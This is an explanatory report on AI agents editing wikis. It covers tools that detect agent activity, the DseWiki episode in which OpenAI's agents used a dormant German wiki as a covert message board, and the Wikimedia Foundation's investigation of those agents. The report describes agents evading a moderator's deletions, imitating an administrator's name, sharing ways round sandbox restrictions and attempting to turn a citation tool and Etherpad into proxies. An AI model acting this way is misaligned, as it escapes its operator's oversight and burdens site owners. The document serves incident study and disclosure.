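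These positions are more compatible than they sound, because one is about what the rules forbid and the other is about what editors can prove. Administrators could block a fast bot on the evidence of its edits alone, without seeing the software. The rule on bot-like editing does not cover a slow agent. To block one under the rest of the bot policy, an administrator has to conclude that a program is running the account, which Wikipedia's public history does not record. The old rules still apply to agents, but the rule on bot-like editing no longer does much to make them easier to enforce.

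Editors may have little evidence of what is behind an account, as the HermeneuticMind case shows. On 19 March editors told the Administrators' Noticeboard that this account was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It was also using residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections and make IP address blocks even less useful than usual. The account stopped editing and an administrator blocked it. It never said what it was, and no operator came forward.

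The Wikipedian calls HermeneuticMind a suspected agent. The evidence does not prove that it was one, since a person with a chatbot and a proxy subscription could have left the same traces. The administrators did not have to settle the question, because whoever was behind the account had ignored repeated warnings about poor edits, which would be a reason to block a human editor too.

Even full access to an agent's writing might not have shown whether a person was directing it. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) examined posts on Moltbook, the network for AI agents, and concluded that no method can tell whether an agent produced a single post by itself or a person directed it. Differences appeared only in averages over groups of accounts. The study's automated search also found private information, such as passwords, locations and operators' identities, in 26.8% of the posts. TomWikiAssist's disclosure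 of its operator's name may therefore be a fairly ordinary kind of failure, but editors can't count on such disclosures.

### Tools that look for AI-generated text

To detect AI edits, English Wikipedia relies mainly on volunteers who read new articles and recent changes. WikiProject AI Cleanup maintains a guide for them, *Signs of AI writing*. Some of the signs it lists are close to proof, such as a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user or mentions the date of its last training update. Others are habits of style that many people share, including promotional adjectives, too many dashes and frequent use of "moreover".

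In August 2025 editors approved a rule that lets administrators delete a new page without discussion if it contains messages meant for the chatbot's user, implausible references to works that do not exist, or nonsensical citations. The rule targets pages that nobody reviewed properly, since any reasonable human review would have removed these signs. It does not cover a page without them, even if a model wrote all of it.

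Edit filters now help the volunteers by checking each edit against a list of conditions, and they can log edits for review. English Wikipedia added a filter for possible AI-generated text on 5 December 2025 and one for citations that may come from an AI tool on 16 September 2026. On 24 September it turned on a paste warning in the visual editor, which works like a word processor. Every other language edition received the warning on 8 October.

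| Tool | What it detects | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer patrol with *Signs of AI writing* | Chatbot phrases, typical style, false or irrelevant citations | Plain prose with genuine, relevant sources |
| Text filter (December 2025) | Edits that match listed patterns of AI text | Text without those patterns |
| Citation filter (September 2026) | Citations that appear to come from an AI tool | An ordinary citation to a real source, even if it does not support the text |
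| Paste warning (September 2026) | Pasted text that carries hidden data from a major chatbot | Text without that data, and edits made outside the visual editor |

The paste warning is the least relevant to agents. It reminds people who may not know the rules while they can still change their minds. An agent has no reason to copy text from a chatbot's window and may not use the visual editor at all.

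All four tools examine text, so they help enforce the March guideline but are little help in enforcing bot approval. They would not flag an agent that adds categories or repairs dates. When they do flag AI-generated text, the most likely source is still a person who used a chatbot.

There are no good figures on how often editors are right when they tag a page as possibly AI-generated, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) reports that editors placed 11,882 of these tags on 11,780 pages between October 2024 and September 2026, or roughly 500 a month. The tag has a field for a reason, but editors filled it in only 50.8% of the time. When it is blank, other editors have to work out why the page was tagged or trust that the tag is right.

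Checking the sources would be more informative, but it takes much longer. Wiki Education began by spot-checking whether the citations in its new editors' work were real. Invented references are the easiest failure to find and the one a careful agent is most likely to avoid, as TomWikiAssist apparently did. In January 2026, Wiki Education warned of a more persistent problem: AI-generated text often made claims that its cited sources did not support. No filter catches such claims, so someone has to read the sources.

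Because some people write much as language models do, the guideline says editors need more than stylistic or linguistic signs before they impose sanctions. It recommends considering whether the text complies with the content policies and looking at the editor's other recent work. This protects innocent people, but it also protects agents from sanctions until someone finds evidence other than their style. Beutler Ink noted that some observers doubted whether anyone could enforce the ban at all.

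### Telling agents from people by their behaviour

Researchers have also tried recording how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, with good results on test websites.

Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website where seven browsing agents and a group of people booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum. The forum task is the closest to editing a wiki. Technical details of the browser were of limited use for detecting agents, since several agents shared the same ones, but behaviour distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. Wang's detector recognised all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of websites, recognised one.

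Existing detectors do badly partly because they sort visitors only into "human" and "bot". *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that agents can use nearly all the interfaces that people and older bots use, so they may resemble either. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), only one of the two-category detectors caught every agent, and it relied on features that happened to differ in the test and were not specific to agents. A detector built to look for agents caught all of them with just two measures of mouse behaviour, even when they disguised their behaviour to varying degrees. At least 99% of the visitors it classed as agents were agents.

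*Humanly* (2026) describes a writing environment that logs how a text is produced and has a detector that judges whether a person or a program did the typing. The detector caught 85% of the submissions by OpenAI's Codex, an agent that controlled the computer with the model GPT-5.5. It wrongly flagged none of the submissions by human writers recruited through Prolific. General language models also judged the activity logs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 90% of the agent's submissions but wrongly flagged 5.9% of the human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 flagged no human submissions but caught only 60% and 15% of the agent's, respectively.

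These figures come from small groups of known agents, and other agents may behave differently. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), most agents used the keyboard far more than the mouse, but Skyvern's behavior looked more like a person's. A detector that relies on how agents behave now will need retraining as the software changes.

Wikipedia would also have trouble using such methods. Its volunteers can see an edit's text, time and account, but not the editor's mouse movements or typing. The Wikimedia Foundation would have to record these for everyone who edits, which would intrude considerably on their privacy, on a site that only recently stopped showing unregistered editors' IP addresses. An agent that submits its edits directly to the wiki's software, as most bots do, would leave no mouse movements to record.

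### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents open 100 of 10,000 new accounts and people open the rest. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 90 agents and 198 people.

| | Agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
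| All new accounts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged accounts, or 31%, belong to agents. An administrator who blocked every flagged account would block 198 people and still miss ten agents. At the 5.9% error rate of Claude Opus 4.8 in the Humanly test, the detector would flag 584 people, and only 13% of the flagged accounts would belong to agents.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common agents are, and nobody knows that for Wikipedia. With the same detector, 83% of flags would be correct if agents held 10% of the new accounts, but only about 4% would be if they held one in a thousand. The 99% in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* can't be carried over directly to a wiki, because it depends on the mix of agents and people in the test. For 99% of flags to be correct in the example above, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person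 in 11,000. Showing that with reasonable confidence would take a study of more than 30,000 people with no false flags. A detector that wrongly flags about 3% of people could still get through a test on 100 people without a false flag.

The example concerns new accounts, so most people the detector wrongly flagged would be newcomers. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) reports interviews with 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Experienced editors knew how to fit the output to Wikipedia's norms and got positive responses, while new editors lacked that knowledge and had their work rejected more often. The paper also cites earlier research which found that anti-vandalism bots drove away well-meaning newcomers by reverting their edits. A wrongly blocked newcomer can appeal, but must work out how to do so and then show that no program wrote the edits, so many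 would probably leave.

A flag is therefore a reason to look at an account, but not enough by itself to justify a block. A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and their errors were unrelated, both would flag 81 agents and about four people. Two checks of writing style would do much worse, because a person whose prose resembles a model's is likely to be flagged by both. Reading the cited sources is a better second step, and it protects the encyclopedia whether or not the account is an agent.

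Editors can also ask an account whether it is an AI agent. After one warning, TomWikiAssist admitted that it was. HermeneuticMind didn't answer, which gave administrators a reason to act without proof. An unapproved agent that edited slowly, cited sources that supported its text and replied politely would pass all of these checks. It would still break the bot policy, but editors would probably find out only if the agent or its operator told them.

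## DseWiki: OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki

Between May and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. They apparently used it as a message board to leave one another answers to research tasks that OpenAI had set. A volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting what they wrote. Independent researchers came across the edits in late August and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed a day later that the agents were its own.

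DseWiki is short for Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki, "German software developer wiki". It is 25 years old, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Anyone could edit it without logging in. The Wikimedia Foundation does not run it, so Wikipedia's bot policy, edit filters and administrators did not cover it.

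### From the first test to the last edits

The main dates come from the researchers' report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Willison (2026) summarised the same day in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 11 May, agents posted edits reading "test link" on a public test page for UseModWiki, a program that runs many older wikis. The technology site tbreak instead reports that the agents tried to edit a group of German wikis that day and first succeeded on 24 May. Both accounts could be true if the test page accepted the edits and the German wikis did not.

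On 24 May the agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki. The moderator noticed on 2 June and started removing what looked like spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, and over the next week the agents made about 13,000 edits, an average of one every 46 seconds.

The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent warned that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically", Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The message named a page to use if the current one disappeared. Agents then copied their pages to names beginning with "ZZZ", which an alphabetical clean-up would reach last. They also opened an account whose name was almost identical to an administrator's and posted some entries under it, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* from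 the news agency dpa-AFX.

The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. A last burst of edits on a different subject followed on 1 and 2 July. If OpenAI did shut agents down in June, it either missed some or later started others that found the same wiki.

Reports differ on whether the episode lasted six weeks or two months. The activity on DseWiki itself lasted about six weeks, and counting from the first test edits gives roughly two months. The moderator noticed nine days after the first post, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is wrong to report that nobody noticed until late August.

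### Answers to timed tasks

OpenAI has not explained what it had asked the agents to do, so the researchers inferred it from the messages. According to dpa-AFX's account of their analysis, the agents had to find information on the web over several rounds, with far less time from the second round onwards. Some agents received questions that others had already answered, so they could respond in time if they found the earlier answer on the wiki, without doing the research. The agents also told one another which questions might come next. Many of the questions were about obscure public statistics, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

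Agents started separately usually share no memory, so one agent can pass its findings to the others only by writing them somewhere they can read. OpenAI had apparently allowed these agents to read the web but not to post on it. They found that they could write to some older wikis anyway, and they used DseWiki to tell one another how to get round other restrictions. On 20 June an agent posted one such method, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it worked, according to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*.

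Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities, but the messages point to a test of web research. Ars Technica may have been thinking of OpenAI's other agent incident that summer, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident began during a hacking test, but OpenAI says the two were unrelated.

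It is unclear how so many agents ended up at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they were still in training, where reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a good score. If agents that used DseWiki scored better, later versions of the model could have tended to go there from the start. Only OpenAI could confirm this. A simpler explanation is that the agents may have kept looking for the same kind of site and found pages that earlier agents had left.

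The messages also discussed avoiding detection and ways to attack the wiki's software. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the attempts to tamper with the site were attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Ars Technica describes the posts as sharing possible attacks, which falls short of carrying one out. A later Reuters report called the agents' use of outside sites closer to spam than to hacking in some ways. That seems fair for most of the 17,000 edits, but the near-copy of the administrator's name is harder to dismiss as spam because it could have misled the people trying to clean up.

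### Why one moderator could not keep up

For five days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to a comment on the report that eChai, a start-up network, republished. At those rates about 1,500 pages would have remained, and the moderator spent the evenings of the next five weeks removing the rest. Business Today (2026) put the total work at tens of hours.

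Accounts of the clean-up mention deletions but not blocks. Blocking the agents by name would have achieved little, because an agent that lost one name could type another. Ars Technica counted 3,700 different names, or about five posts per name. A speed limit would not have helped much either. Even in the busiest week, all the agents together averaged between one and two edits a minute, while English Wikipedia lets a single bot make about twenty.

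Blocking addresses might have worked better. According to Centrum.cz, 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computers in data centres. Blocking all of Azure's addresses could shut out legitimate bots and people on company networks if a wiki is busy, but DseWiki had only two edits a year to lose. Somebody would still have had to examine the server logs, recognise the addresses and have the access needed to block them. The agents' messages also discussed software that hides a user's address. Closing the wiki to visitors without a password would have been simpler, but it would have removed the openness that defines a wiki.

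English Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators and many more volunteers who check recent changes, while DseWiki had one moderator with some free time in the evening and nobody to complain to. Many of the names on DseWiki suggested a link to OpenAI, but none of the reports mentions an agent that gave the moderator the kind of contact that Wikipedia's bot policy requires.

### How many edits there were

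News reports give three totals. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts there, and several other outlets gave a figure of 18,000. According to Centrum.cz, the researchers counted 18,000 posts across all the public wikis they examined, so about 1,000 were probably on other sites. Ars Technica, dpa-AFX and ICTbusiness mistakenly place all 18,000 on DseWiki. The Reuters figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with the other two.

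These numbers are fairly reliable because wikis record every change. The researchers used DseWiki's edit history to rebuild the pages that the moderator had deleted, and they published their data. Willison turned the data into a database that anyone can search. DseWiki had also had so few edits in the previous decade that the researchers were unlikely to mistake people's contributions for the agents'.

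### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The four researchers were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. After the Hugging Face break-in, they looked for other traces of AI agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of site an agent with limited access might still be able to post on. Its suggestions included early wikis.

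The speed and narrow subject matter of the edits made it clear that programs had written them, probably during a test. It was harder to work out whose programs they were.

About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can choose such a name on an open wiki, and language models sometimes name the wrong company when asked who made them. But a hoaxer would have needed a reason to spend weeks posting statistics on a site nobody read.

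The Azure addresses are also weak evidence that the edits came from OpenAI, which sometimes uses Azure, because many other businesses use it too. The addresses do show that nearly all the edits came from one provider's data centres, which fits one large operation better than thousands of unconnected people.

The visits to the wiki are stronger evidence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. Seetharaman and Satter report repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, though these may have been different visits. No public report about DseWiki existed in June, so OpenAI's staff had little reason to open a dormant German wiki unless something in their own systems had led them there. This evidence depends on the researchers having identified the visitors correctly,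 but it would have been much harder to fake than a name.

OpenAI confirmed in a statement on 5 September that it ran the agents but, as dpa-AFX noted, it confirmed nothing else in the researchers' account. The claims about the number of edits, the imitation of an administrator and the apparent purpose of the messages are based on the researchers' data, which others can check.

### A chemistry class and other sites

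Within hours of the report, other people began finding similar messages elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. He belonged to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

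*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters report by Satter and Seetharaman, compared the findings of six investigators or groups, whose counts differed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites, Von Arx's group 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff at least ten. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten, but Reuters could not check each claim. The counts were also not fully independent, because several investigators searched for text they had first seen in the DseWiki data.

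| Site | What investigators found | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki for a high school chemistry class in Massachusetts | Close to 30 edits between May and July, with links to help with tasks | Several reports name it; its owner did not reply to Reuters |
| Text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa | Most investigators found activity on such sites |
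| Link-shortening services at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto | At Vanderbilt, tens of thousands of requests for one news page | Most investigators found them; Toronto was looking into it and Vanderbilt did not reply |
| Wikis about games, a hobbyist site about text editors, two Polish tech workers' personal sites | Traces of similar activity | Less certain; none of the owners replied |

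The details of the chemistry wiki, the text-sharing sites and Vanderbilt's log come from *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). The article also reports DeGraff's finding that agents had used access keys other people had left exposed online to fetch crime figures from an FBI website. The figures were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private database.

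Matching text on two sites is good evidence that the same group of agents used both, if the messages date from before 4 September. After that date, anyone could have copied phrases from the published data. An old wiki's edit history usually shows when a message was posted, but dates are less certain on a site without one. Matching text identifies a company only if investigators can trace one of the sites to it. In some cases they also found Azure addresses. Axios reported that most of the finds were only a handful of posts, that much of the material had not been independently confirmed, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The researchers were confident enough in ten of the new sites to add them to their report.

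Axios also wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, which is slightly too narrow. OpenAI said in its statement that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but did not name them. When Reuters asked how many there were, the company replied that it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had not found anything else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. That answer does not rule out dozens of small message boards.

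### What OpenAI knew and when it spoke

OpenAI has not said when it learned about DseWiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials found out weeks before the 4 September report and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the break-in. But if OpenAI staff visited the wiki shortly before the edits stopped on 22 June, someone at the company knew more than two months before the public did. Both accounts may be right, since the people running the task could have ended it in June without senior officials hearing of it until later.

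Reuters also cited four people who said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. A spokesperson said that claims that the legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. Willison called this denial quite narrow, and it does not address resistance from anyone else or the delay in telling the public. Nolan wrote that employees had described pressure from executives to keep quiet, but the Reuters report of 4 September describes only the secrecy and the resistance to a wider inquiry.

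Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to hide something when the evidence was on public websites. But the evidence had been there since May, and no outsider had reported it until researchers went looking.

On Saturday 5 September OpenAI published a statement on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. OpenAI called the episode the "wiki incident" and classed it as misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. It said the case was similar to others it had already written about. It also said that neither OpenAI nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework within weeks. The company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

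Later in September OpenAI added that it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident, NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reported. The distinction has some merit, since nobody has reported stolen data or lasting damage on DseWiki. But the owner of an affected website doesn't learn from a research publication about similar behaviour that the site was involved or whom to ask for help. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the case immediately.

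The claim that no standard existed is also open to question. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or two in the worst cases, according to Nolan. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the press informed the Commission first.

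No law in the United States required disclosure. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed there so far would not cover such events. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now report a possible case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether it warrants publication. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no deadline. Varghese writes in *OpenAI plans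 regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex, a category meant particularly for cases involving third parties. The DseWiki case also involved third parties, so the framework might not have made OpenAI disclose it any sooner.

OpenAI published the framework on time, along with six case reports. DseWiki had prompted the promise of a framework, but the list of cases in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* does not include it. Two of the cases resemble DseWiki. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, agents exchanged files through a public hosting site although their task allowed only local files. OpenAI described the six as a first set and not a full account of known cases.

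### The wiki's host on responsibility

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the hosting and software for DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis. He told Reuters in early September that OpenAI had not contacted him. He preferred not to say whether he had contacted the authorities. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners. Its statement of 5 September mentioned notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways, but that sentence was about the Hugging Face investigation.

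He said that the person who runs DseWiki had spent hours cleaning up. He did not blame the agents, which he thought had only done what their makers created them to do. He said responsibility lies "not with a supposedly moral machine, but with the people and organizations behind it".

Von Arx thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted its agents to write on the open internet or coordinate with each other. This view is compatible with Leitner's. OpenAI set the tasks and time limits, started the agents and chose the restrictions that failed to keep them from posting, so it could be responsible for the edits even if nobody there ordered them. Unlike in the TomWikiAssist case, the same company developed the model and operated the agents, and it could have stopped them at any time.

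## The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation of OpenAI's agents

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unauthorised activity on its sites by AI agents it believed OpenAI was running. The agents had edited several wikis, tried to misuse two of the Foundation's tools and downloaded large amounts of data. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised any systems or data, or that they had coordinated with one another on its sites, as OpenAI's agents had on DseWiki.

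Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wrote the statement. According to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), the investigation followed reports of similar behaviour by agents elsewhere. It concentrated on OpenAI, so it does not show what other companies' agents may have done.

### Edits to test pages and a citation tool

Almost all the edits were tests on pages that wikis set aside for testing. The wikis included Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, according to Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms*. Deckelmann gave no total, but the Foundation published a list of the edits in a data file dated 4 October. Editors can check the list against each wiki's public history, but the history does not show which company was behind an account.

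TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* is wrong that the edits were on private wikis. Deckelmann wrote that they did not appear on "pages with visibility to general readers", which describes test pages on public wikis. Anyone can open these pages, but people looking up a subject would not normally come across them. Greig (2026) writes in *Wikimedia Foundation*, an article for the news site The Record, that the edits "were not published". This is also misleading, because edits to test pages appear immediately, like any others.

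The Foundation pointed out that nobody had sought bot approval. The test edits may not have needed it, at least on English Wikipedia, where operators may try a handful of edits on test pages without approval. Whether this exemption covers the agents depends on how many edits they made on those pages.

A few other, more serious edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation believes they were meant to turn it into a proxy, which fetches data from other services on someone's behalf. Citation tools often visit a web page to collect its title, author and date. If an agent could make one fetch other material, the requests would come from the tool's servers, and the agent might reach sites that its own restrictions block. The Foundation called these edits only "potentially malicious" and did not say whether the tool ever fetched anything for the agents.

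### Notes on Etherpad

The agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and to use it as a proxy. The introduction to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Des agents « voyous » d’OpenAI détectés dans des projets Wikimédia* (2026), a French translation of the statement, mistakenly mentions some successful attempts, but its list of findings states that they failed, as does the English original.

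Other agents, which the Foundation thought were probably also run by OpenAI, used Etherpad as intended, to take notes on their tasks. The Foundation saw no sign that these notes became a message board like the one on DseWiki, although TechSpot reported that the agents apparently tried to coordinate on the wikis.

The finding that the agents did not coordinate is fairly convincing for the wikis, because they keep every edit and thousands of messages like those on DseWiki would have been hard to overlook. It is a little less certain for Etherpad, where an agent could have read another's notes without changing the document.

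The Foundation also found no evidence that the agents had obtained private information held on its servers. This matters to editors because that information includes the IP addresses behind temporary accounts.

### Millions of requests and the outage in May

The agents mostly downloaded data. The Foundation believes they made millions of requests to its APIs, the interfaces that give programs direct access to data. They also crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, where researchers and developers can search Wikidata's facts. Deckelmann wrote that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May.

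Several reports stated the connection more firmly than she did. Cybernews stated as fact that the downloads contributed to the outage, and Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reported that the agents seemed to have triggered it. TechSpot wrote that the outage had prompted the investigation. Gulf News' *Wikimedia says rogue agents made unauthorised edits and millions of automated requests* correctly described the link as unconfirmed.

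Engineers recorded their work on the outage in a public Wikimedia Foundation task, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). On Thursday 7 May, scrapers, which are programs that collect data in bulk, began overloading the query service's database, and many users' queries timed out. The overloaded database also started rejecting updates from the Foundation's own software, so its answers went out of date. The growing delay in updates then triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself. The trouble affected only one of the two data centres.

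On Friday the engineers limited the traffic of scrapers they had identified from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, but the outage continued over the weekend. On Monday they examined the query service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had not revealed. Once they restricted it, timeouts returned to their normal level. The engineers did not explain why the sample had missed it. The scraper may have sent relatively few but very demanding requests, which would hardly stand out among the traffic of every Wikimedia site.

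The Foundation's later incident report records an outage of nearly 95 hours, from 15:10 UTC on 7 May to 13:50 UTC on 11 May, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. The engineers later lifted the limits, which had also affected legitimate users.

Neither the task nor the incident report names OpenAI. The Foundation has not said when OpenAI's agents sent their queries, or whether they were the scraper that the engineers found on Monday, one of the others, or only a small part of the load. Even 900,000 queries would average fewer than three a second over the whole outage, but a demanding query can occupy a database for much longer than a simple one, so the number of queries alone doesn't show how much of the load came from the agents.

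The service was already fragile. Novaknown notes that it depends on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018, and scrapers had taken it down completely in January. OpenAI's agents may therefore have worsened an existing problem without being its main cause.

### How the Foundation recognises automated visitors

*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation by Chris Petrillo and Birgit Müller, product managers at the Foundation, describes its general problem with automated traffic. People mostly read popular pages, and the Foundation keeps copies of these on caching servers around the world. Crawlers follow every link, including those to pages that hardly anyone reads, so their requests more often reach the main data centres, where they cost more to answer. Many crawlers also send requests at a high rate.

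These patterns help to separate programs from people, but they don't identify the operator of a program. For that, the Foundation depends largely on what visitors disclose about themselves. It expects them to follow several policies:

- The user-agent policy concerns the label that a program attaches to its requests to say what it is.
- The API policy covers programs that request data through the Foundation's interfaces.
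- The robots policy covers programs that crawl its pages. A file called robots.txt also tells crawlers which links to leave alone.

Dishonest or careless visitors can ignore these measures. Petrillo and Müller reported that some crawlers disregarded robots.txt, got around rate limits and used false identities. They wrote that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". Wikipedia's bot approval has a similar weakness because it also relies on operators to come forward.

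Without a reliable label, engineers have to block traffic by its other features, which can also block people who have done nothing wrong. According to Novaknown, an engineer hastily applied a block during the January attacks on the query service that also rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour.

### Why the Foundation could not be certain

In May the engineers could restrict a scraper by recurring features of its requests without knowing who ran it, and finding out would not have restored the service any sooner. The Foundation looked into who ran it only after learning what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere.

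The Foundation drew on its own investigation and on research by three outside groups, METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack, Novaknown reports. Its statement does not explain which evidence pointed to OpenAI. Deckelmann wrote in the introduction that the Foundation "can confirm" activity by OpenAI's agents, but in the detailed findings she wrote only that it believed OpenAI ran them or that this was likely. The more cautious wording is more reliable, because a website's owner sees only the requests that arrive, while the agents' operator also has records of the instructions behind them.

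Even the operator may need a long time to find out what its agents did. OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, which cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Petrillo and Müller noted in 2025 that large companies do not always know what their teams download, and that several teams may collect the same data separately.

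It is also unclear whether OpenAI had warned the Foundation. The company said that by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of possible activity by its agents. The Foundation says it discovered the activity itself, but has not said whether it received such a notice.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed the individual findings. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri thanked the Foundation for the details and said the two organisations were reviewing the activity together. He also said OpenAI had not yet verified whether its agents were directly responsible for the May outage, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*, which cites The Verge. OpenAI had conceded more about DseWiki, confirming within a day that the agents there were its own.

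Neither organisation appears to have published a result of the joint review since then. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) did not mention it in the highlights of its 11 November bulletin, which covered the period since 24 October.

In mid-November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. They include METR and Transluce, whose research had helped the Foundation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine how well OpenAI aligns and monitors its models, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. This work may help prevent similar incidents, but it does not include tracing past traffic to other organisations' websites, so it is unlikely to establish what happened in May.

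### What the Foundation wants from AI companies

Deckelmann called bots and agents "part of the future of the web" and set out conditions for them, rather than asking AI companies to keep them off Wikimedia's sites. She said companies should monitor their agents and prevent the risks they create. At a minimum, non-profit website owners should be able to identify a company's systems easily and choose how those systems interact with their services. She also said companies that profit from agents should directly help avoid and repair the damage.

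The demand for identification is the most practical of these, since labels would have shortened the search in May and probably spared some legitimate users from the limits. But labels would work only if agents kept them when doing something their operator had not intended. An agent that tries to fetch data through somebody else's citation tool, for example, makes its requests appear to come from that tool. OpenAI would still need to monitor its agents, because it can see their actions before they reach another website. The demand for repair is vaguer, as Deckelmann did not say who should assess the damage or whether the Foundation wanted OpenAI to pay for any of it.

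The Foundation already has a paid service for heavy users of its data, Wikimedia Enterprise. Petrillo and Müller explained the reasoning behind it by saying that Wikimedia's content is free but its infrastructure is not. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that the Foundation has partnered with several technology companies to provide data in this more orderly way, but that OpenAI is not one of them.

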